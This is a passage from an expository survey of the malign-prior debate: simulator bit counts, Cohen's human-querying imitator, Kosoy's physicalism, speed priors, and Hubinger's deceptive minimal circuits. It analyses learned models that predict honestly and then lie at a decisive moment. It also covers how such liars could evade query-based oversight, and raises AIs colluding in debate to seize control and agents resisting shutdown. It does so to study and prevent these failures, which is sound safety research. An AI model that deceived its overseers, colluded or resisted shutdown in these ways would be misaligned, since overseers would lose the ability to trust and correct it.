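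Simulators can't avoid this by choosing fewer targets. If a civilization imitates only one stream in a hundred, it gives each of those streams a hundred times as much weight, a gain of nearly 7 bits, but it has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of picking this user's stream. If different civilizations choose different streams, about a hundredth of them choose this one, so the total weight they give it is unchanged.

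Christiano also used the number of predictions the simulators want to influence to estimate how many bits it takes to specify a target. If there were 2^100 equally attractive predictions, choosing one would take 100 bits, however awkward the rule for reading the camera from raw physics. By this estimate, the simulators might save far more than 35 bits compared with the direct program, which has to contain that rule, but they would save none compared with a mechanical program that samples from the same list of predictions.

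The bit count therefore depends heavily on the 30 bits for the mechanical program, and nobody has written such a program. When Christiano asked for a candidate, Cohen said he didn't know how to encode it but presumed that a simple concept would have a fairly simple encoding. Christiano had objected in 2016 that the program has to describe the user's prior, but Cohen thought the simulators faced the same overhead. Advanced beings can arise only in a world that can support very large computations, and worlds that organize themselves into simple computations seemed to him at least as common as worlds that organize themselves into life.

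That reply seems incomplete. Many different computations could arise in such a world, and the program needs one that selects important predictions. Intelligent beings with a motive can work out for themselves that they should run that one. Cohen could answer that he has already counted 15 bits against them for choosing this plan from everything else they might do. But then the argument depends mostly on the motive, which neither of them had a good way to estimate.

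### Scanning for deliberate signals

Christiano thought Cohen had made the simulators' program longer than necessary. Cohen's version specifies one world, makes the machine wait and then specifies a channel in that world. The mechanical program can scan across many possible worlds for important predictions, so Christiano proposed a simulator program that also scans. It would look for some pattern that a civilization trying to influence the prior could produce, then print the data encoded there. A single scan would replace the first three entries in the ledger.

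Cohen accepted that this would save a significant number of bits. Even for a program that doesn't scan, he lowered his estimate for finding a channel from 40 bits to 25 (range 15 to 60), because the rule for reading the output could use some of the scan's features. This reduces the simulators' total from 96 bits to 81, and the gap from 66 to 51.

He also wanted the scan to look for patterns that somebody seems to have made on purpose, not just patterns that somebody could make. If such a program found several signals, it would also need a rule for combining them or choosing between them, and another for turning their physical form into bits.

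They disagreed about which scan is shorter. Christiano found it hard to imagine a program for finding important predictions that didn't have a simpler counterpart for finding deliberate signals. Cohen's preliminary guess was that the two scans were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. They didn't combine this guess with the other bit estimates. If Christiano is right that the scan for signals is shorter, combining them gives it 15 to 22 bits, compared with 30 for the scan for important predictions.

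| Motives that count | Simulators' total in bits | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating and lying (20 bits) | 35 to 42 | 32 to 1 up to 4,096 to 1 against the simulators |
| Lying only (5 bits) | 20 to 27 | 8 to 1 up to 1,024 to 1 in their favor |
| Neither | 15 to 22 | 256 to 1 up to 32,768 to 1 in their favor |

The result changes sign depending on whether the decision to interfere costs anything. (If the scan for signals is the longer of the two, the simulators lose in every row.)

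Christiano thought that his program could largely skip the 15 bits for deciding to imitate important streams, because it scans for signals and skips all the worlds where nobody sends any. It therefore doesn't matter how rare the senders are, whereas a program that specifies one world has to pick a world whose inhabitants decide to send signals.

That seems right, but a civilization might also send a signal for other reasons, such as leaving a monument or greeting its neighbors, and a scan for deliberate patterns would find those signals too. The program therefore needs extra bits to pick out the signals that imitate the data of important users, and it needs more of them when such signals are a smaller share of those detected. If the simulators' scan is 8 bits shorter and 5 bits are still set aside for lying, the simulators have more prior weight than the mechanical program when this share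 is above one in eight. If the scan is 15 bits shorter, a share above one in 1,024 is enough. Neither Cohen nor Christiano estimated this share. A scan that recognized only the right kind of signal would raise it, but would take more bits to describe.

The exchange ended without agreement. Christiano thought the comparison between signals and cameras was so lopsided that it hardly needed precise numbers, and he was mainly unsure whether any advanced civilization would have the motive. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) still hold that sampling from important worlds directly is much simpler than having intelligent beings do the sampling. They call it a mistake to treat the camera's location as an opportunity for the simulators, because the simulators have to specify it too. They thought Christiano had accepted this in 2021, but they couldn't get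 clarity on it in later conversations.

Cohen and Hutter also argue that if the simulators' explanation were the simpler one, people should believe it about their own lives. This doesn't follow for someone who distrusts the prior. In another discussion in 2021, Christiano said that the simplest algorithm for good prediction would probably involve reasoning about which aspects of reality matter, but that he didn't infer from this that reality works that way.

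### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen had a practical reason to care about the relative odds of honest and lying programs. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an AI that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. It starts with a large set of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the human act. At each step it considers only the models with the most weight, and it takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the AI asks the human to choose.

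Suppose the group contains the true model and a simulator model that has made the same predictions for years. The human must now choose between sending an invoice and transferring all the company's money to a stranger. The true model gives these actions probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the simulator model gives them 1% and 99%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it sends the invoice 1% of the time, transfers the money 1% of the time, and asks the human the other 98% of the time. An ordinary mixture that gave the simulator model 1,000 times the weight of the true model would transfer the money about 99% of the time.

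The protection depends on keeping the true model in the leading group. A model belongs to the group if its current weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number the designers choose. If simulators have 1,000 times the true model's weight, α has to be below about a thousandth for the true model to belong. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true model starts with weight w, it stays in the group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to a hundredth of w makes this at least 99%.

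A smaller α makes the imitator ask more often, because more models have to agree before it acts alone. If A is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking, over all time, is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Since this is finite, the imitator queries the human less and less over time. But with α at a hundredth of w, the limit is roughly 24 million × A / w⁴. Each extra bit in the length of the true model halves w, which multiplies the limit by 16. The paper also gives a limit on the probability of a disaster under the imitator if that disaster would have been very unlikely under the human, as long as the true model stays in the group. This limit weakens in the same way as w falls. All these results assume that the true model is in the original set, an assumption the paper acknowledges is often unrealistic.

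The imitator can do far better than the theorem guarantees. In one simulated test, it learned to recommend restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it queried the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. If the models started with equal weights, the theorem's limit for this case is above 10^50, which is too high to be useful for a run of that length. However, the test did not include any deceptive models.

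Cohen and colleagues suggest raising w by letting the human act for a while at the start, since most models would soon make mistakes and lose their weight. This works less well against simulator models, which predict correctly until they make a deliberately false prediction. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), the post that announced the result, Cohen said he expected all the models still leading after this period to predict the human well. The relevant weight would then be roughly the true model's weight divided by the weight of the deceptive models.

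Cohen thought that the number of questions would grow at most in proportion to the lying models' advantage, which he found tolerable because he expected them to have none. He reasoned that a lying model has to compute the truth and also decide when to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should be a shorter program by itself. Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole. A short program can generate a much longer one and then run it, and if a detailed model of a human is compressible, the shortest way to produce it may be such a program. He added that if the models are a trillion bits long, a difference of 100 bits between an honest one and a lying one, or one part in ten billion, would not be surprising.

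The number of lying models is a bigger problem for the imitator than their weight. Cohen pointed out that one question is enough to stop a single model's lie, even if that model has a huge lead. But Christiano argued that if one lying model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there must be about 2^100 lying models that are no longer than the true one, because one can add up to 100 bits to the short model in any way. If each of them lies at a different moment, the imitator may need a separate question for each.

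Cohen expected many of the lying models to choose the same moments to lie, since some decisions matter much more than others, and one question would then expose all of them. Christiano thought competent liars would avoid a moment at which the imitator was almost certain to ask. He argued that if the human will answer a billion questions and there are two billion lying models, the imitator must be no more than 50% likely to ask at some of the two billion best opportunities. Cohen replied that the lie itself prompts the question, so a lying model can't find a moment when the imitator won't ask while the true model is in the group. It could succeed only if the designers lost patience with all the questions and raised α.

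In the same discussion, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy sketched a method with a much better limit on the number of questions. It assumes that the human is predictable, that every choice has two options, that the true model's prior weight is at least δ, and that the lying models' combined weight is at most ε. The AI acts alone only if one option leads the other by more than ε, or if no surviving model favors the other option. At first, each question eliminates roughly half of the remaining weight, so about log2(1/ε) questions bring it close to ε. After that, each question might eliminate only one model of weight δ, so the AI may need about ε/δ more. With ε at 2^−20 and δ at 2^−30, the total is about 20 + 1,024 questions.

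Christiano accepted the calculation for a predictable human, and expected the number of answers needed to grow as the square of ε/δ for one who acts partly at random. But he assigned significant probability to ε/δ being 2^100 or more, and believed Yudkowsky did too. The AI might then need about 10^30 answers from a predictable human and about 10^60 from an unpredictable one.

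## Kosoy's diagnosis and physicalist agents, 2021 to 2025

Cohen and Christiano disagreed about how many bits simulators could save in the universal prior. Vanessa Kosoy thought the universal prior itself was not to blame. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu remarks that ignoring running time gives the prior an unintuitive notion of simplicity. In her review of the essay, Kosoy objected that such remarks make the problem look like a quirk of one strange prior.

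Kosoy expected the problem in any powerful Cartesian agent that prefers simple explanations and can reason well about what simulators elsewhere would want. A Cartesian agent, such as AIXI, uses hypotheses that directly describe its own inputs and outputs and don't include the agent as a physical part of the world. She uses the term "metacosmology" for the study of which simple worlds produce intelligent life and what their civilizations want.

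None of this requires unlimited computing power. An agent can't simulate other universes in detail, but it might estimate what their inhabitants tend to do, much as a demographer can forecast the number of births without predicting any particular one. Kosoy therefore didn't expect a speed prior to help, and she thought neural networks could have the same problem. She also thought it dangerous to rely on an AI being too weak for metacosmology, because that protection disappears as the AI improves.

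### The Holy One

Kosoy illustrated this with a story. Seven wizards summon an enormously intelligent being, the Holy One, to repair a weakness in their cosmos before monsters break through it. She wakes up with no memories but a strong desire to help whoever summoned her. She soon understands the world's laws far better than its scholars, and the repair looks easy. But she keeps wondering why she is the Holy One rather than the chief wizard, a monster, a milkmaid or some water in the sea.

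The Holy One can't answer this question from the world's laws, so she turns to metacosmology. She finds that many simple universes contain civilizations that would want to simulate a world like hers. They would focus on her point of view because she is the one worth influencing, and they would write her simulated observations into the simplest part of their own universe that they could control. She concludes that these simulators are her true summoners and prepares to serve them.

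The simulation hypothesis needs fewer bits than the ordinary one to locate the observer, though it explains the world's laws no better. Under the ordinary hypothesis, it is an arbitrary fact that the observations are the Holy One's, and specifying it takes many bits. If simulators produce the observations, their aims explain why the observations are hers, and the rule for reading their output can be short.

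Kosoy illustrated the saving with a figure of 100 bits in a podcast interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. If the simulators' hypothesis is 100 bits shorter, it is 2^100, or about 10^30, times as likely. Cohen would add that his mechanical program also explains the Holy One's position, since it directly selects observers whose decisions matter. The story gives her a reason to doubt the direct program, but it doesn't rule out a mechanical program without simulators.

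The milkmaid has much less reason to think she is in a simulation, because simulators gain little by deceiving her. The two could therefore share all their evidence and still disagree. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same prior can't knowingly disagree about a probability, but his theorem doesn't apply to Cartesian agents, because each one's prior is about its own inputs. An AI could likewise conclude that it was in a simulation when its user, given the same evidence, should not.

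### Byrnes's doubts

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes found the story's reasoning strange by human standards, and was confident that no metacosmological argument would ever get him to stab his family. He argued that people learn what is good from many concrete examples, so a person in the Holy One's position would probably become attached to the chief wizard standing there rather than to the abstract idea of "my summoner".

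Kosoy asked him to suppose he was highly confident that simulators would send his family to heaven if he stabbed them and to hell if he didn't. Stabbing them for their own good would still feel wrong, but people already let surgeons cut them open for the same reason.

Byrnes couldn't imagine being more than 95% sure of any such argument. However coherent it was, he would still doubt whether he should be thinking about metacosmology at all. Kosoy thought Byrnes felt this way because nobody yet knows much about metacosmology, and that he might find it more convincing if it explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain.

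He also suggested building an AI that stops and asks a human whenever its motivations conflict. Kosoy replied that the AI would stop constantly if it did this for every small conflict. If it ignored small conflicts, the simulators would win, because a Cartesian agent gives their hypothesis nearly all the weight and barely registers a conflict.

Byrnes then asked whether Kosoy would come to believe the simulators' story if she studied metacosmology. He reasoned that if she wouldn't, a clever AI with humanlike priors shouldn't either. She answered partly that simulators have different reasons to target different minds, so the AI and its user needn't reach the same conclusion. She also thought, more tentatively, that a Cartesian agent might learn to reason about the world from outside its own point of view. One of its hypotheses would then be a reasoner with its own goals, such as getting the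 agent to give it more weight. The agent might stop believing in simulators but come to trust this other mind, which didn't share its goals.

Neither of them could test how a real AI would respond. Byrnes's doubt applies more to a system whose motives come from concrete examples than to AIXI, which acts on whatever its prior implies.

### A towel over the camera

In late 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel presented infra-Bayesian physicalism, an alternative to the Cartesian agent. One of their complaints about Cartesian agents applies even without simulators. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. The AI might hypothesize that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, at which point a constant of nature changes. A physicist would dismiss this, because a particular camera is a very complicated object and there is no reason for the laws of nature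 to refer to it. But "all pixels black" is a very short description of the AI's input, so for a Cartesian agent the exception adds only a few bits to the hypothesis.

Kosoy and Appel argued that for practical learners, the harm from a long bridge rule can grow much faster than its length in bits, even though the error bound lets an agent learn a 1,000-bit hypothesis after a limited number of mistakes. In one of their examples, an agent gets a reward only for entering the right password. Each wrong guess eliminates just one possibility, so a password of 20 binary digits can take about a million tries.

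### Physics and arithmetic in one hypothesis

Kosoy and Appel wanted hypotheses that describe the world as a physicist would, without reference to any observer. The agent then has to find itself in the world described. This is difficult for an ordinary Bayesian, because an agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains the agent. (The AI researcher Cole Wyeth later made a related point about predictors that run inside the world they predict.)

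They used infra-Bayesianism, an earlier theory of Kosoy and Appel's in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges each action by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set, without weighing which distribution is more likely. Suppose it sees one bit a day and has a good theory of the even days but none of the odd days. A Bayesian who wrongly treats the odd bits as fair coin flips may fail to learn the pattern of the even days as well, but an infra-Bayesian can learn it while assuming nothing about the odd bits.

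Each physicalist hypothesis covers the state of the physical world together with the results of computations, and the agent can be unsure of both. The two are linked. For example, when someone runs a program on a laptop, the number on the screen depends on what the program computes.

Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, uses 7 × 9 to explain the link between computations and the history of the world. If that history is compatible only with the answer 63, the world has run the computation. If it would be equally compatible with 16 or 42, nothing in it depends on the answer, so nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

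The bridge transform is a mathematical operation that determines which computations a world runs. Roughly, it compares how the world would look if a program gave one output with how it would look if the program gave another.

Take a program that outputs 0 or 1, and a hypothesis on which the output affects the color of a lamp.

| Program's output | Chance the lamp is red | Chance it is green |
|---|---|---|
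| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |

The two rows overlap by 30% on red and 10% on green, or 40% in all. That part of the world's behavior could be the same whatever the program outputs. The bridge transform therefore allows a probability of at most 40% that the world isn't running the program. This limit would be 100% if the rows were identical and 0% if they had no overlap.

An agent locates itself by applying this test to its own program, which takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and returns its next action. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares how the world would look if its program, given a red room as input, raised its left hand with how the world would look if it raised its right. If the two differ, then under that hypothesis the world is running the agent's program on the input "red room", so the agent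 should expect to see a red room.

The agent's own program identifies its observations, and the agent already has that program, so no separate bridge rule adds to the length of the hypothesis. A hypothesis in which a constant changes when the pixels go black also loses its advantage, because it must describe the camera in terms of fundamental physics.

The number of copies of a program doesn't matter to a physicalist agent. Kosoy imagines two servers running the same AI in different rooms, then side by side, and then one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. She sees no clear point at which two copies become one, and concludes that a world either runs a program on a given input or doesn't. A computer's thickness therefore makes no difference, whereas in Christiano's version of UDASSA a thicker computer gave the mind on it more weight. Simulators also gain nothing by running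 the same history a trillion times.

### How much of the simulators' advantage goes

Simulators could still run a physicalist agent's program and feed it false observations, and Kosoy and Appel don't claim otherwise. But simulator hypotheses lose the large advantage they got from a simpler bridge rule, so they should no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true hypothesis. This might be enough for safety methods, such as Cohen's imitator, in which an AI acts alone only if its leading hypotheses agree.

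A critic argued in an online exchange with Kosoy that this wasn't enough, because simulators would still benefit from selecting important predictions. If their hypotheses had more than 99.9999999% of the probability, an AI that consulted only its leading hypotheses would never consult the true one. To prevent this, the true hypothesis would have to be within about 30 bits of theirs, and the critic doubted that removing bridge rules alone could achieve that.

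Kosoy replied that without bridge rules, only the laws of physics are left to explain. She asked what a simulation could explain about those laws that the true hypothesis couldn't.

One possible answer is that the simulators' laws may be shorter. In the invented example from the start, the simulator program's laws and starting conditions took 240 fewer bits than the direct program's, so the simulation hypothesis would lead by 240 bits if no bits were needed for locating. But the result also depends on how selective the simulators are, meaning how likely they are to run this particular agent on the inputs it has received. If they do so in only one of 2^240 cases, the lead disappears. If they run the agent on almost every possible input, Kosoy and Appel expect the simulation hypothesis to have little effect on the agent's choices, because everything happens whatever the agent does.

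The critic preferred to change how the agent makes decisions, so that it would choose actions for their effect on what it values and use induction only to work out those effects. Suppose simulations are 1,000 times as likely as reality, but the agent's choice matters a million times as much in reality. The real case then has 1,000 times the influence on the decision, even though the agent is almost sure it is simulated. Kosoy thought her theory already did something similar, because it compares whole policies by their consequences.

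This defense works only if the agent knows what it values. An AI that learns its values by watching a person relies on induction, which simulators can interfere with. In another discussion, a commenter imagined simulators who convince the AI that its user is a "muman", a creature that looks human but wants what the simulators want. An AI that accepted this would serve the simulators even if it cared only about its real user. The critic agreed that simulators could attack a method like this whether or not it used bridge rules.

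Kosoy also thought an AI would sometimes be right to believe in simulators. If the only explanation for the strength of electromagnetism were that simulators like to simulate worlds where it has that strength, it would be reasonable to think about what else they like. She hoped to ensure that an AI and its user would come to believe in simulators on the same evidence, if they did so at all.

### The monotonicity principle

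A physicalist agent's preferences must all be about which computations run. If it wants paperclips, it wants computations to run that amount to a physical world with many paperclips, and a simulation of such a world counts as much as a real one. In the 2021 version, its preferences must also obey the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never count as worse.

The principle follows from an asymmetry in the bridge transform. An agent can become certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the world might reveal it. For example, the agent can't rule out that something smaller than any known particle encodes the thoughts of suffering people.

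This matters because the agent judges its actions by the worst case. Suppose it can either start a program or leave it off, and the outcome it prefers is worth 10 points.

| What the agent wants | Worst loss if it starts the program | Worst loss if it leaves it off |
|---|---|---|
| The program to run | 0 | 10 |
| The program not to run | 10 | 10 |

An agent that wants the program to run will start it, but one that wants it not to run expects to lose 10 points whether or not it starts the program, because the program might be running somewhere else. The second agent so has no reason to leave the program off, even if the program is a mind in agony.

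For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome, and Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get the agent to accept shutdown. For an agent with wider concerns, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and creating another world can't make things worse, however miserable that world is. But most people can imagine lives and worlds worse than nothing.

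Kosoy and Appel weren't sure what to make of this. They thought it most plausible that people aren't perfect physicalists, but they also considered that the theory might be wrong in some way, or that one should accept its odd conclusions. They also suggested that an agent can never be certain that death is the end, in which case a person who prefers death to some terrible life might be putting some probability on an afterlife.

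They expected the practical harm to be limited, since an AI would go badly wrong mainly when every option was terrible. But *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that, with some reasonable extra assumptions, the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism even without physicalism, and treats this as a significant flaw.

Kosoy later found that physicalism could make other safety methods worse. In debate, for example, two AIs argue against each other, and each is supposed to gain exactly what the other loses. The monotonicity principle rules out such opposite goals. The AIs could instead help each other take over the world, and then each could run its own program on the input "I won the debate".

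An AI rewarded for good forecasts has a similar incentive to seize control and run itself on inputs it can forecast perfectly. Kosoy concluded that, for most safety methods, using physicalism to defend against simulators would do more harm than good. She thought physicalism needed a method in which the AI learns what its user values.

### Ogren's version

Ogren's 2025 account, which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, removes the monotonicity principle and replaces the old bridge transform with a conservative one. Of the possibilities the old transform allows, the new one starts from those in which the world runs as little as possible. Kosoy informally reads this to mean that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis gives a reason why it must. An agent can then believe that a program isn't running, so it can act to prevent the program from running.

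The new version keeps the rule that a hypothesis can't assign certainty to the result of a calculation, such as 7 × 9 = 63, unless something in the world has carried it out. Similarly, if one program's output determines whether a second program runs, the world must run the first one too.

The conservative transform lacks a useful property of the old one, that ruling out possibilities in a hypothesis never adds new ones to the result. Ogren gives a small counterexample, with one program that outputs 1 or 2 and a physical world that has only one possible state. If a hypothesis leaves the output and its relation to the world completely open, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running. A narrower hypothesis that rules out the output 2 makes it certain that the output is 1, so by the rule about knowledge the program must be running, a possibility that the broader hypothesis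 excluded. The old transform avoids this because it never excludes the possibility that a program is running.

Kosoy and Appel had mentioned a similar way to escape monotonicity in 2021. They called it cheap and rejected it because they expected that losing monotonicity would make the agent worse at learning. Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle contained something true about learning. An agent can discover that a program is running, but evidence can't make it confident that a program isn't running, so an agent that cares about preventing a computation has to rely partly on its prior.

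### What remains unproved

The case that physicalism weakens simulators is still informal. The 2021 work left a natural simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses to later research, and did not calculate how much weight simulators would have under one. Kosoy told Filan she hoped to prove a theorem like Aumann's for physicalist agents, so that an AI and its user in the same world would reach the same beliefs. In her exchange with the critic, she said she had neither a proof nor an exact statement of the theorem.

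There is also no proof that a physicalist agent learns well. Kosoy expected to be able to prove some simple results. For example, if an agent can run a harmless experiment that reveals which world it is in, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. Ogren still considers the lack of results about learning the biggest gap in the theory.

Part of the difficulty is that an agent can't safely try everything in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Kosoy has since sketched a definition of learning that avoids this problem by having the agent learn only about mathematics, using a computer on which it can experiment freely. Its beliefs about the physical world, including any belief that it is in a simulation, would still depend on the prior.

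## Priors that can be computed, 2019 to 2026

Christiano's argument concerned a prior that no machine can compute. Any real agent has to use a computable substitute, and simulators can influence the agent only if their programs keep enough weight in that substitute. This looks doubtful at first, because a real agent can't wait for very slow programs, and a program that computes a whole world until its inhabitants take over is extremely slow.

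### Charging for running time

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted a prior that takes computing time into account. His *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) starts from the principle that the total probability of all strings that take more than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t. Strings that need more than a million steps would then have a thousandth of the total probability of strings that need more than a thousand.

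His speed prior comes from a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program p of at most i bits runs for 2^(i − length(p)) steps. In phase 20, for example, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program gets 32. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before it and gets half the weight:

S(x) = Σ 2^−i × (Σ 2^−length(p)).

The outer sum covers the phases, and the inner sum covers the programs that print x in phase i. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) explains the idea with random typing. The typist has to type a time limit and then a program, and a program that exceeds its limit prints nothing.

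Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) showed in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that, apart from a constant factor, a program that takes t steps contributes 2^(−2 × length) / t to Schmidhuber's prior. They proposed a variant in which it contributes 2^−length / t, so doubling the running time halves the contribution, as does adding one bit of length.

In the earlier camera example, the direct program is 1,000 bits long and the simulator program is 990. Suppose the direct program takes 2^400 steps (about 10^120) to print the camera's record, while the simulator program takes 2^450 because its world has to produce a civilization that then simulates ours.

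| | Direct program | Simulator program | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2^−1,000 | 2^−990 | 2^10 to 1 for the simulators |
| Variant by Filan and colleagues | 2^−1,400 | 2^−1,440 | 2^40 to 1 against them |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2^−2,400 | 2^−2,430 | 2^30 to 1 against them |

Under the variant, the simulators' program remains more probable than the direct one only if it takes less than 1,024 times as long to run. Schmidhuber's prior counts length twice, so under that prior the simulators' program can take up to about a million times as long and still be more probable.

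The simulators might not be slower. The direct program computes every galaxy, although hardly any of them affect the camera, while the simulators could compute only what the camera will see. If this let their program finish in 2^350 steps, it would be more probable than the direct program under both speed priors. But a shortcut that describes no simulators, or any world at all, might be more probable still. A 1,100-bit program that predicts the camera's output from rules of thumb in 2^40 steps is more probable than either of the others.

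Under a speed prior, running time can also shift the odds between two programs that make the same predictions, whereas the universal prior keeps those odds fixed. Filan and colleagues prove that programs that slow down too much as the record grows lose their share of the probability under such a prior, even if they predict perfectly. Suppose the direct program's running time grows in proportion to the length of the record, and the simulator program's grows with the square of that length. As the record grows from a thousand bits to a million, the odds shift against the simulator program by another factor of a thousand. If the simulators' world is slow to get started but the program then keeps pace with the direct one, this effect doesn't lower its odds.

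The limit on total error is only slightly weaker than under the universal prior. If a 1,000-bit program takes n² steps to print n bits, its weight in the variant after a million bits is about 2^−1,040. The predictor's total error is then at most 1,040 × ln 2, or about 721, compared with 693 before. The limit grows without bound, by about 1.4 each time the record doubles in length.

Both speed priors are computable. According to Filan and colleagues, the known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential time for theirs, and no method can compute either in polynomial time.

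### Searches inside small programs

A speed prior works against simulators because they need a whole world to exist in, while a compact reasoner with its own goals does not. In *Open question*, Christiano had asked whether the smallest circuits that solve a task are free of such reasoners, called daemons. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and its size measures how much it computes.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the smallest circuit that does a task well is sometimes deceptive, meaning that it performs well only while that serves some other goal. Suppose the task is to play a million different games well on average. If storing a strategy takes 1,000 gates per game, a circuit that stores them all needs a billion gates. A circuit that learns each game as it plays might need only ten million, so the smallest good circuit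 would be one that learns. If this learning produces a deceptive strategy on one of the games, the smallest circuit for the whole task is sometimes deceptive.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined the term mesa-optimization for when a trained model is itself an optimizer. Hubinger's argument about circuits shows that making a system as small as possible doesn't rule out mesa-optimization, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens. One commenter noticed that the proof would still work if "deceptive" were replaced with any other property that the learned strategy has on some game.

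The argument also depends on the inner learning going wrong on at least one game. Another commenter accepted it, but asked whether the search for a small circuit caused the failure. If it did not, penalizing computation might still help, provided one could apply the same penalty to any learning inside the circuit.

### Cutting off length and time

Commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* debated a simpler computable prior in 2025. One of them proposed giving equal probability to every program of exactly N bits and running each for at most T steps. Short programs still have an advantage. One in 1,024 of the N-bit strings begins with a given 10-bit program, and if that program ignores the bits after it, all of those strings behave exactly as it does.

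This cut-off induction has an error bound much like Solomonoff's. It loses at most about K bits of prediction accuracy in total compared with any K-bit program that runs within the time limit. The commenter found finite, computable objects easier to reason about and thought the method behaved sensibly.

An opponent answered that a time limit usually excludes the true laws of physics, because computing our universe takes far too long. A limit of 2^100 steps would exclude both programs in the table above. The programs that remain aren't descriptions of reality, so it's less clear why anyone should trust them in new situations. One of them could well be a more efficient induction method with a better prior. The defender replied that science outside particle physics also consists mostly of approximations. The opponent answered that people judge a scientific theory by its own complexity and don't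 count the approximations they use to work out its consequences.

The defender and the opponent also disagreed about whether an inner induction method could be the shortest program for the data. The defender thought a general method that finds and runs a good predictor would almost never be shorter than the predictor itself. The opponent replied that a description of even a moderately complex world can easily be longer than a description of a good learner.

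An inner learner has more weight than the best direct description of the data if its prior improves on the outer, cut-off prior by more bits than it takes to describe the learner. For example, suppose the cut-off prior gives the data a probability of 2^−10,000 through its best direct description, and a 500-bit learner with a better prior gives the same data a probability of 2^−9,000. The learner's total is then 9,500 bits, so it has 2^500 times the weight of the direct description. If its prior were only 300 bits better, its total would be 10,200 bits, 200 more than the direct description.

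The defender relied on the error bound to exclude learners with harmful goals. The opponent replied that such a learner predicts very well on average and can wait any length of time before making a false prediction. It could also make false predictions only about actions that nobody is likely to take, and so never be caught. The opponent offered about $400 for a post explaining how the bound rules out this behavior.

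The opponent seems right, because the bound still allows a few well-timed false predictions. A cut-off on length and time rules out simulators who need a whole world to be computed, but it doesn't rule out a compact learner that predicts well until one decisive moment.

### Approximations that never agree

The defender also said that cut-off induction depends only slightly on the choice of machine. Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* gives a reason to doubt that computable priors in general have this advantage. Unlike universal priors, different computable approximations may never converge on the same predictions, however much data they receive.

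His proof uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any prior that a machine can compute, it builds a sequence that the prior predicts badly. The sequence starts with a 0. Each later bit is a 0 if the prior gives a 1 at that step a probability of at least one half, and a 1 otherwise. A program can produce this sequence because the prior is computable, yet the prior never gives any bit after the first a probability above one half. It therefore gives the first 101 bits together a probability of at most 2^−100, and the complete infinite sequence a probability of zero.

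Every computable prior therefore rules out some computable pattern. A second prior may rule out a different pattern and give the first prior's pattern a positive probability. For example, if the first prior treats bits as fair coin flips, the construction produces an endless string of zeros, which many other priors give substantial probability. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart (2018) that at least one prior in such a pair must give a positive probability to their disagreement growing toward the maximum as both are updated on the same evidence.

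Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences would make them agree in the long run. But they would all rule out certain computable patterns before any data is observed, which Solomonoff's scheme was meant to avoid.

The designer's choices matter more to the probability of being simulated when the prior is made computable by a cut-off. Under a universal prior, changing the machine shifts the odds between a direct program and a simulator program by a limited number of bits. But one designer may set a time limit that admits the simulator program while another sets one that excludes it, and their priors then differ by an infinite factor. If the simulator program agrees with the data until a decisive moment, the designers can't learn from earlier observations which limit was right.

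### Simulators in a loop

Nostalgebraist objected in 2024 that no computable world can run the universal prior, so any users the simulators can simulate must rely on a computable substitute. Christiano's argument shows that simulators might influence the universal prior, but not that they could influence the substitute.

Nostalgebraist expected the substitute to favor fast programs, since people would adopt it because it worked well in practice. A program that computes irrelevant galaxies for billions of years before printing anything would then have very little weight. The simulators could therefore study the substitute but couldn't influence it. They would be able to influence only the prior it replaced, which they can't study.

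He also saw a problem with time. The simulators can influence a user only if the user's method runs the simulators' world. So to simulate that user, they must simulate a method that is running their own world, which contains the computer doing the simulation, and so on. Each level also has to compute many things that have nothing to do with the user. If one trip around this loop makes everything a million times slower, then when the simulators' world is a trillion years old, the copy of it inside their simulation is only a million years old. By the time the copy reaches the moment when the user reads the output channel, that moment is far in the simulators' past.

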